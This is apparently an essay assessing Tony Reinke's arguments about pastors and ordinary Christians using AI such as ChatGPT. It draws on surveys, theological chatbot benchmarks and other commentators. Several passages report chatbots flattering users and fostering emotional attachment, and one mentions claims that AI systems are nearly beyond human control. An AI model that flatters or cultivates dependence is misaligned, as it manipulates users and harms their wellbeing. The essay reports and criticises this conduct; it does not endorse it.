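Even a task that looks clerical can include some of that work. In *Why Pastors Should Question AI for the Sake of Their Souls* (Nealon, 2026), a Presbyterian pastor in Colorado describes using ChatGPT to trim his sermon manuscripts to thirteen pages, which cut his editing time from as much as two hours to twenty minutes. When he couldn't decide what to cut, he used to take a short walk and pray about what his church needed to hear. He stopped taking those walks once ChatGPT was suggesting the cuts. He could have continued to walk and pray, but the difficulty of editing had prompted him to do so.

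Reinke describes two pastor friends who use ChatGPT every week. One spends the first hour of Tuesday morning discussing Sunday's text with it, including the Greek, the hard parts, possible outlines, illustrations and connections to concerns in his church. He then asks for an eight-hundred-word summary, prints it and thinks it over for the rest of the week. Part of that hour falls within Reinke's 70 percent, since outlines and applications are more than information. But it comes early, and if he spent ten hours a week preparing, he would have nine left to test the suggestions and absorb the text.

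The other friend does all his early research in ChatGPT, then dictates every point he wants to make. He pastes these notes back into the chat, sets a length, and gets an organised first draft ten seconds later. The ideas are his, and dictating them may have made him think hard. But Reinke counts putting the text "into my own words" as part of the 70 percent, and this pastor has left some of that to ChatGPT. He may still do most of it if he reworks the draft until he would say every sentence himself, but if he reads it out mostly unchanged, he has skipped work that Reinke considers essential. He also has no second source that might expose an error in the research.

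### The rule that never comes

Reinke doesn't judge either friend. Just after describing them, he voices the question he expects from the audience, "Tony, where's the line? What are the rules?", and promises to return to it. He ends instead with "better questions" about what it means to preach and to listen, and offers his eight marks as convictions to keep in mind. He comes close to a rule when he says that AI mustn't write sermons but can organise and edit them. That doesn't settle the second pastor's case, because turning dictated notes into a draft is both writing and organising.

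Piper's rule against uncredited composition would allow most of what the first pastor does in his hour on Tuesday, although Piper dislikes ready-made outlines. The rule would forbid the second pastor to use the draft, or at least require him to tell his congregation about it.

Piper's rule is easier for a tired pastor to apply on a Saturday night than Reinke's marks, which require him to judge whether he has really absorbed the passage. Tired people judge that badly. But a pastor can follow Piper's rule perfectly and still preach a text that hasn't affected him at all, which Reinke's marks would reveal. Reinke had just quoted Piper's episode and may have expected his audience to take the rule from Piper, but he doesn't say so.

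He had some reason not to list permitted uses, since he observes that the uses of AI expand every week. He could have drawn a more durable principle from his own estimate, that pastors may use AI to shorten the search for information but should keep whatever work makes the text sink in. Nealon's walks show that pastors would need to pay honest attention even when applying this principle.

### Prophets, rivals and borrowed sermons

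An obvious objection to the lecture is that Ezekiel was a prophet who received his message directly from God, whereas a pastor explains a book that anyone in the room can read. Reinke replies in a footnote that the difference "amplifies our need for greater due diligence." He quotes the Puritan Samuel Smith, who argued in 1632 that if Paul studied Scripture after Christ had called him in person, ministers without such a calling must study even more.

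That works as an argument for study, but it gives less support to the marks that depend on the prophet's special experience, such as God directing when Ezekiel spoke. Reinke could have based most of his case on texts written to ordinary Christians and their leaders, several of which he cites. Colossians 3:16 tells all believers to let the word dwell in them richly, and 1 Timothy 4 tells a church leader to devote himself to reading and teaching.

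Philippians 1:15–18 poses a bigger problem. Some people were preaching Christ out of envy, hoping to make Paul's imprisonment more painful, and Paul rejoiced anyway because "whether in pretense or in truth, Christ is proclaimed". The *ESV Reformation Study Bible* notes that they differed from the sincere preachers in motive, not in message. ChurchLeaders concludes that Paul was more disturbed by a defective gospel than by defective preachers. These rivals lacked love, Reinke's sixth mark, but Paul still calls what they did preaching. So the marks seem to describe good preaching, and a sermon can lack some of them without becoming worthless. Even when Paul writes that a speaker with knowledge but no love is nothing, he doesn't claim that the hearers gain nothing.

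Paul's rivals, however, were people who could believe the gospel and repent of their envy, so his joy at their preaching doesn't show that a machine can be a preacher. It does suggest that true words about Christ can do good even when the source is badly wrong inside. Reinke seems to accept something like this, since he describes without criticism a church youth ministry whose printed cards link to a chatbot. The chatbot answers questions about the meaning of life from the Bible, then steers the conversation towards an invitation to the next youth gathering.

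Augustine, in *On Christian Doctrine*, cites the same verse from Philippians to show that a bad man can preach the truth, though he thinks a speaker's life persuades hearers more than his style does. Two chapters later he says that men who speak well but can't compose may memorise and deliver what others have written, provided they deceive nobody. He adds that they make the words their own by living in harmony with them. He even allows a wicked but eloquent man to write a sermon for a good man to preach.

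If he is right, a preacher can absorb a sermon that he didn't write, and the writer's lack of love doesn't spoil it. This counts against treating "my own words" as essential to preaching. But he permits this only for men who can't write their own sermons, and Piper would say that such men shouldn't be pastors.

Reinke's conclusion that AI can't preach, like Piper's point that it has no affections, largely leaves open whether preachers should use it to prepare sermons. To argue for limiting that use, Reinke also needs a claim about how AI's help affects the preacher, and most of the wider debate is about that effect.

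### Does AI make good preachers better?

Most pastors already use AI in their work. Barna's *New Research* reports a December 2025 survey of 442 American Protestant pastors, in which only 13 percent said they never use it. Half brainstorm with it, 36 percent use it for biblical or theological research, and 24 percent write or edit sermons with it. Michigan Public's *We asked clergy if they use AI to help write sermons* (2025) gives Barna's figures from 2024, when 12 percent were comfortable using AI to write sermons and 43 percent saw its merits for preparation and research. The 12 percent figure measures comfort and the 24 percent figure measures use, so the use of AI to write sermons may not have doubled.

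Other surveys give quite different totals. ChurchTechToday's *The 2026 State of AI in the Church* (2026) reports that 64 percent of preaching leaders had used AI in sermon preparation, up from 43 percent in 2024, and that 46 percent of respondents had not disclosed any AI use to their congregations. Groups that promote AI to churches ran that survey, and its 509 respondents may include disproportionately many enthusiasts. Christianity Today's *Young, Educated, and Urban Pastors Are Most Likely to Use AI* (2026) reports that Lifeway Research found only 10 percent of pastors using AI regularly and another 32 percent experimenting with it. Among churchgoers Lifeway surveyed, 44 percent saw nothing wrong with using AI in sermon preparation and 43 percent disagreed.

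Lifeway also found that 84 percent of the pastors it surveyed were concerned about errors in AI content, and 55 percent were concerned that God has always shared his word through people and AI isn't a person. The second concern is close to Reinke's argument.

Brad East makes the fullest case for keeping AI out of preaching and teaching. In Christianity Today in September 2023, he argues that ministers should ask whether to use a technology before they ask how. He accepts tools that extend a pastor's work, such as a phone call between visits, but thinks AI tempts pastors to let it replace that work. Pastors might use it to write sermons so that they have more time for real ministry, but East considers writing the sermon real ministry, and he says a preacher discovers what he thinks as he writes. He denies that ChatGPT is just another commentary, because commentaries are "guides, not ghostwriters"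 and each has an author with a living voice.

This is a strong objection to having ChatGPT draft a sermon in ten seconds, but a much weaker one to a pastor talking through a passage with it on Tuesday and writing the sermon himself. The lack of an author is a reason to trust ChatGPT less than a good commentary, and a pastor can allow for that by checking its answers. East recommends that elders give pastors enough time to study, so that shortcuts lose their appeal.

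Pope Leo XIV is as strict, urging priests in *Meeting with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome* (Leo XIV, 2026) to resist preparing homilies with AI, because an unused mind weakens like an unused muscle and because AI "will never be able to share the faith". Reinke agrees with the second reason but still welcomes AI's help, so they must disagree about what that help does to the preacher. Mirante (2026) takes a position between them, allowing AI to supplement preparation but warning that dependence on it can short-circuit the formation of preachers and future church leaders.

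Reinke closes the lecture by predicting that AI, used wisely, "will make good and faithful preachers even better." Ben Palka, a pastor in Washington, D.C., would agree. He never asks ChatGPT to write his sermons, but he might ask it how a 25-year-old technology entrepreneur would hear Colossians for the first time, and he says his sermons have become "way better". He is judging his own work, however, in a profile published by ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, *How pastor Ben Palka uses ChatGPT to to deepen human connections* (2026). The technologist at The Gospel Coalition disagrees, arguing that AI "raises the floor" for weak writers but does little for experts. He was comparing himself with the models of 2025, and he expected their academic shortcomings to shrink quickly.

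Both men are talking mostly about the quality of sermons. By Reinke's marks, a preacher gets better by absorbing more of the Bible and loving his people more, and sharper illustrations don't do that for him. AI could help him only indirectly, by raising a question that sends him back to the text or by saving hours that he then spends on prayer, study or his congregation. Reinke offers no evidence that pastors spend the saved time this way, and Nealon found that he himself didn't. The prediction is more plausible for time saved outside sermon preparation. Barna finds that events, staff management and administration take up most of pastors' calendars, and a pastor who lets AI handle scheduling gives up none of the seven hours.

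## Using AI in daily Christian life: Reinke's advice on discernment

Most Christians who use AI will never prepare a sermon with it. Christian Today reported in an October 2026 headline that half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible. Reinke addresses these ordinary users in the Phoenix lecture and in his interview with Joel Woodruff. He gives them few rules but suggests several ways to tell a good use from a bad one.

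### What is possible and what is helpful

In Desiring God's text of the lecture, Reinke calls AI a "dormant superpower", a free assistant whose full range of uses nobody knows. He thinks people adapt to a new technology in two stages. First they push it as far as they dare to find out what it can do, and then they cut back to the uses that help people flourish. He says the iPhone and social media have followed this pattern, and he asks his audience to distinguish what is "possible" from what is "helpful".

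The Spurgeon hologram belongs to the first stage. Reinke takes the idea to its extreme to see what he can learn from it about preaching. This harms no one because he only imagines it. Exploring an idea becomes riskier when it means carrying it out.

His own example shows how much riskier this is. Once you are certain that enriched uranium can blast an enemy into oblivion, he says, "only then" do you start to think about how it could generate 30 percent of Scottsdale's electricity. But a British government committee reported on uranium as both a bomb and a source of power in 1941, before anyone had built either. The bigger problem with the example is how people became certain that the bomb would work. The Americans tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, but the first full test of the uranium design was the attack on Hiroshima, which killed tens of thousands of people who had no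 say in it.

Social media harmed its users more slowly, but they also learned about the harm late. The Gospel Coalition's *AI Christian Benchmark*, a 2025 report on how chatbots answer religious questions, describes companies whose algorithms identified what kept people opening an app, including posts that upset them. Those algorithms had been shaping relationships and mental health for more than a decade.

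Reinke gives parents the opposite advice. He told Woodruff that children should first learn good habits on a device that uses the home Wi-Fi, where parents can limit time and content. Parents should then watch the child for several years before allowing a smartphone. The child starts with what is helpful and gets more freedom later. Reinke doesn't explain why adults should start at full throttle with AI.

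Whether to set limits before using AI or after probably depends on whether the user can undo the harm. Anyone can delete a dull devotional and lose only a few minutes. But someone who types a friend's confession into a chatbot can't be sure of getting it back, and someone who consults a program before every decision may have a fixed habit before he notices. In such cases, it makes more sense to set limits first and relax them later.

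### Morning devotions in ChatGPT

Reinke experimented with ChatGPT in his own morning devotions. He gave it his Bible-reading schedule for the day and read the passages it printed from the English Standard Version. He then asked for a 2,000-word, sermon-like summary that combined all four readings into one devotional, with applications, to prepare him for the day. He told an audience in Phoenix in 2025 that he had been "consistently shocked at how accurate, orthodox, and helpful" the results were.

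Relying on a language model for the text of a Bible passage seems needlessly risky, because it can change a word without any sign, and a printed Bible avoids the problem. The devotional is closer to an old practice, since Christians have read daily devotionals by Spurgeon and others for generations. ChatGPT's version follows the reader's own schedule, but it has no author who has tried to live by it.

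Reinke had also spent eight months interviewing Christians who build AI tools. Some were making bots that search Christian websites and answer questions from what they find. Friends of his were building chatbots for theology questions, and one had made an "interactive Bible counselor". Another tool lets readers ask questions about a publisher's whole backlist, which helps sell the books. He reports all this with enthusiasm and doesn't sort the tools by risk, although a counselling bot that misjudges a suicidal person could contribute to a death, whereas a bot that misdescribes a book may waste a buyer's money.

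### Which pattern does the program follow?

Reinke's appeal to Paul's pattern of sound words may explain why ChatGPT can give orthodox answers, but a user also needs to know which pattern a program will follow when the prompt doesn't specify one.

The Gospel Coalition tested this in 2025. Its researchers asked the free versions of seven AI platforms seven questions that people often type into Google, such as "Who is Jesus?" and "Did Jesus rise from the dead?" Seven Christian scholars graded the replies by hand. A score of 65 or more out of 100 meant broad agreement with the Nicene Creed, a fourth-century summary of Christian belief, and 80 or more meant agreement with the fuller statements of historic Protestantism.

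In *AI Christian Benchmark Executive Summary* (Graham, 2025), the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and the answer engine Perplexity tied for the highest overall average score, 64. They were followed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (61), OpenAI's GPT-4o (59), xAI's Grok 4 (52), Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet (50) and Meta's Llama (40).

The researchers deliberately left out any context, so these results are less damaging to Reinke's argument than they look. They say that every platform could score 100 if the user asked for answers consistent with the Nicene Creed and a particular tradition. The models could therefore give orthodox answers but didn't do so by default. Llama, for instance, replied to the question about the resurrection that there is "limited empirical evidence to support or refute" it. Reinke had supplied plenty of context by giving ChatGPT four Bible readings and asking for something like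 a sermon, and Piper had asked for an answer in his own theology, so both men were likely to get ChatGPT's most orthodox answers. A teenager who typed only "Did Jesus rise from the dead?" would have got a more hesitant reply from most of these models.

The 2026 edition covers 46 models and adds tests of ethics, Bible knowledge and emotional attachment. Its French version, *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026* (Graham and Noble, 2026), reports an average ethics score of 2.3 out of 5 when the question didn't mention Christianity and 3.9 when it did. One pair of questions asks whether adultery is wrong if one's spouse fully agrees to it, first in general and then "in Christianity". Naming the faith therefore helps a great deal but doesn't guarantee a sound answer. Graham and Noble don't expect secular companies to give Christian answers unprompted. On basic theology, the models still tend to present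 many views by default.

A chatbot's orthodoxy also depends on its version. In 2025 DeepSeek outperformed American models on theological reliability, but Chinese models no longer do. Much of Grok 4's output had covered agnostic and sceptical views, yet The Christian Post's *Grok AI chatbot affirms divinity of Christ, citing historical record* (2026) reported in October that Grok was attracting wide attention for affirming that Jesus is divine. A widely shared exchange is much weaker evidence than a graded test, because a user's wording or earlier chats can shape the reply. Still, a Christian who found a chatbot reliable in 2025 would need to check it again against Paul's pattern of sound words, which has not changed.

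Everyday questions raise a different problem, because many of them don't look religious. In May 2026, researchers from Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities tested models for the AllFaith Benchmark. According to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), the questions covered topics such as grief, marriage and addiction, and 1,125 American adults rated whether they expected religion in the answers. Baylor University reports in *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* that most people expected religious perspectives on ethical questions, but nearly all of the 14 models offered none.

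A woman who asks a chatbot how to forgive her husband may get sensible advice that contains no false doctrine but doesn't mention God. Applying Reinke's standard of accuracy and orthodoxy wouldn't reveal this omission.

Users can close much of that gap themselves. In The Gospel Coalition's *Can You Rely on AI for Theology?*, Mike Graham, who led the tests, recommends turning first to the Bible and to books. Those who do ask a chatbot should state their church and its confession, as a Presbyterian pastor might name the Westminster Confession. That works for people who know their tradition well, but newcomers often don't know what to name. Pastors seem to want help with hard questions despite the risk. Mbah's *Most pastors wary of AI misinterpreting Scripture, polling finds* reported in November 2026 that American pastors overwhelmingly worry about AI misreading the Bible, but most don't want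 it to avoid difficult theology.

### Quick answers and slow growth

In November 2023, after talking with companies that were building Christian chatbots, Reinke told Woodruff that much of the AI movement misunderstood spiritual formation, the slow growth of a Christian's character and faith. Better answers can't remove this concern, because a chatbot still gives the impression that every difficulty has an immediate fix. He said God works at an "agricultural pace", through seasons of pain in which he may seem to withdraw and many answers never come. Christians work through those seasons with other people.

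Reinke's use of ChatGPT in his devotions fits this warning better than it first appears to. He asked it to summarize passages he had already read as part of daily Bible reading, which is a slow practice, and not to resolve a crisis.

But his praise for those mornings is little evidence of spiritual formation, because he had only recently begun, and a devotional can be accurate, orthodox and helpful one day and forgotten a few days later. His remark that Satan can snatch away orthodox AI outputs applies to devotionals too. A reader who has ChatGPT find the connections between four passages and then suggest how to apply them gives up part of the work of absorbing the Bible. He could do more of that work himself by writing down his own thoughts before he asks for the summary.

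The Bible counsellor is much harder to reconcile with the warning. If a widow asks it why God let her husband die, it might reply in five seconds with true statements about providence and the resurrection. By Reinke's account in 2023, she may have to live for months without an answer, and she needs people who will stay with her during that time. A well-designed bot could tell her so and urge her to call her pastor. General-purpose chatbots mostly don't do this; Graham and Noble find that most platforms won't encourage people to go to church unless asked. His friend's counsellor is the tool on Reinke's list that most needed the warning, but he doesn't repeat it when he mentions the counsellor in 2025.

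### How the chat format shapes its users

Keith Plummer, dean of the divinity school at Cairn University, thinks conversing with a chatbot can mislead people. He told The Gospel Coalition that he had asked one why it calls itself "I" if it has no self. It replied that using "I" made the conversation easier for him. Plummer suspects the companies want people to forget they are dealing with an algorithm. He said "There's no regret there whatsoever" when a program apologises for a mistake.

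He also objects to how little effort the format requires. People often mature by struggling with a problem or searching for the right words, and he calls the belief that ease is the highest good "completely antagonistic to a Christian view of life." His objection holds even if every answer is orthodox. Someone who gets a courteous, complete reply within seconds, at any hour, may lose patience with a friend who needs a week to think, or with a prayer that seems to get no answer.

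RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) argues that chatbots attract people with spiritual longings partly because they flatter and commiserate, and that developers have strong financial incentives to increase this appeal. In 2026, Graham and Noble found that behaviour encouraging emotional attachment was still a serious problem in Silicon Valley's models, especially GPT.

Reinke could accept all of this. His earlier book *12 Ways Your Phone Is Changing You* is about how a phone changes its owner's view of the Christian life, and he told Woodruff that a local church brings people together with the elderly and the disabled, whom he never meets in his social media feed. A chatbot exchange involves even fewer people, since it includes only one user and a program. In the lecture, though, he judges ChatGPT by what it writes.

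Some of the damage is avoidable. A user can tell a chatbot to stop complimenting him and to ask him questions before it answers, and people still have to do some reading when a search bot sends them to a full article. But few people change the default settings, so Plummer's objection holds for most use.

### Servant or idol

"Technology is a wonderful servant and a terrible god," Reinke says near the end of the lecture. The Old Testament prophets mocked idols that couldn't see, hear or speak. Reinke warns that people who turn to AI out of laziness or to make themselves look important will find an idol that can do all three. He adds that AI isn't necessarily an idol, which places the fault in the user's heart.

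In Isaiah 44, which The Gospel Coalition quotes in its 2025 report, a carpenter burns half a log to bake his bread and carves the other half into a god. The two halves differ only in how he treats them.

This test works best for the motives Reinke names. A student who submits a chatbot's essay out of laziness can recognise that motive in himself. But a lonely man who talks to a chatbot every night may be neither lazy nor vain. He wants comfort, which is a good thing to want, and he may come to depend on the program for what he once sought from God and his friends. He would learn more by asking what he has stopped doing since he began using the chatbot.

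The comparison with wood is also limited, because a company can train a chatbot to please its users so that they keep coming back. The Gospel Coalition warns that this kind of flattery could turn AI into a god made in the user's own image. A user can't use a motive test to judge how much the chatbot is influencing him.

### What building intelligence teaches about people

Reinke is more hopeful about what AI could teach people about themselves. The British novelist and scientist C.P. Snow described two cultures, the humanities and the sciences, each with its own way of exploring human life. Kevin Kelly, an American writer on technology, adds a third, which Reinke calls "maker culture", whose members learn about a thing by trying to build it. Engineers who make a robot walk on two legs learn how bones, joints and muscles work together, and researchers build simulated societies to study real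 ones. In the same way, Reinke argues, failures in attempts to build intelligence reveal how deep, complex and unique human intelligence is.

Arguments based on what AI can't do get weaker as AI improves. Graham and Noble reported in 2026 that AI scores very highly on multiple-choice questions about the Bible and outperforms humans. Anyone who argued in 2022 that no machine could match a believer's knowledge of Scripture would have needed a different example.

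AI's successes can also be instructive. If a program with no faith can beat Christians at a Bible quiz, then knowing the facts of the Bible doesn't require believing it. Christians already knew that, but the result makes it harder to mistake a high score for spiritual health. Reinke's argument against the Spurgeon hologram also doesn't depend on the technology failing.

Kelly's argument therefore supports only the modest claim that building a machine can force people to ask what they meant by preaching or intelligence. Building it doesn't answer the question, and Reinke took his answer from Ezekiel, while Piper took his from the belief that God made people to enjoy him. A machine's success at a task also doesn't show how people do it, since the machine may work differently, as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. Reinke's claim that each attempt at AI reveals more about human intelligence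 than decades of neurobiology goes well beyond his examples.

### Extinction, work and social harms

The lecture begins with a long quotation from Elon Musk, from September 2024. Musk predicted an 80 percent chance of abundance, in which goods and services cost almost nothing, and "only 20 percent probability of human annihilation." He then said the most likely problem was how people would find meaning once AI could do everything better than they can.

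Reinke takes up Musk's last point and says that "a crisis of human value" is what keeps Musk awake. He asks where people will find purpose when nobody will employ them, refers his audience to eight pages of *God, Technology, and the Christian Life*, and says he will skip the subject that night. Musk had encouraged this focus by calling meaning the likelier problem. But a 20 percent chance of AI killing everyone would matter more than a probable crisis of purpose, and Reinke never returns to that estimate, either to dispute it or to say what Christians should do if it is roughly right.

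Later he lists the dangers that people "must figure out":

- surveillance and the loss of privacy
- the reduction of human identity to data
- bots that replace human relationships
- workers who lose their skills
- the spread of misinformation online

Reinke, an evangelical, calls these concerns real and says that the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, a January 2025 document on artificial and human intelligence, addresses them well. But he then moves on to Kelly without giving his listeners his own view of any of them.

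The Woodruff interview was similar. Woodruff mentioned the idea that machines would take over the world and asked whether technology could be dehumanising. Reinke addressed only the second point, with his account of transhumanism. Neither the interview nor the lecture discusses regulation or technical safety, meaning how engineers might keep a powerful system under control.

Moore (2026), another prominent evangelical, has since focused on the danger of losing control of AI. His September article in Christianity Today, *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*, is about AI executives who say their systems are almost beyond human control, and its summary raises the question of why no one cares. Reinke's advice to explore first and cut back later is least suited to this danger, because nobody would be left to cut back.

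Reinke's trust in God's rule over technology does not excuse him from addressing limits on AI companies. He trusted God with his children and still used a router device that cut off their internet connection at set times. He therefore has no reason in principle to oppose limits on AI companies, though he would still have to say which limits he wants and who should enforce them.
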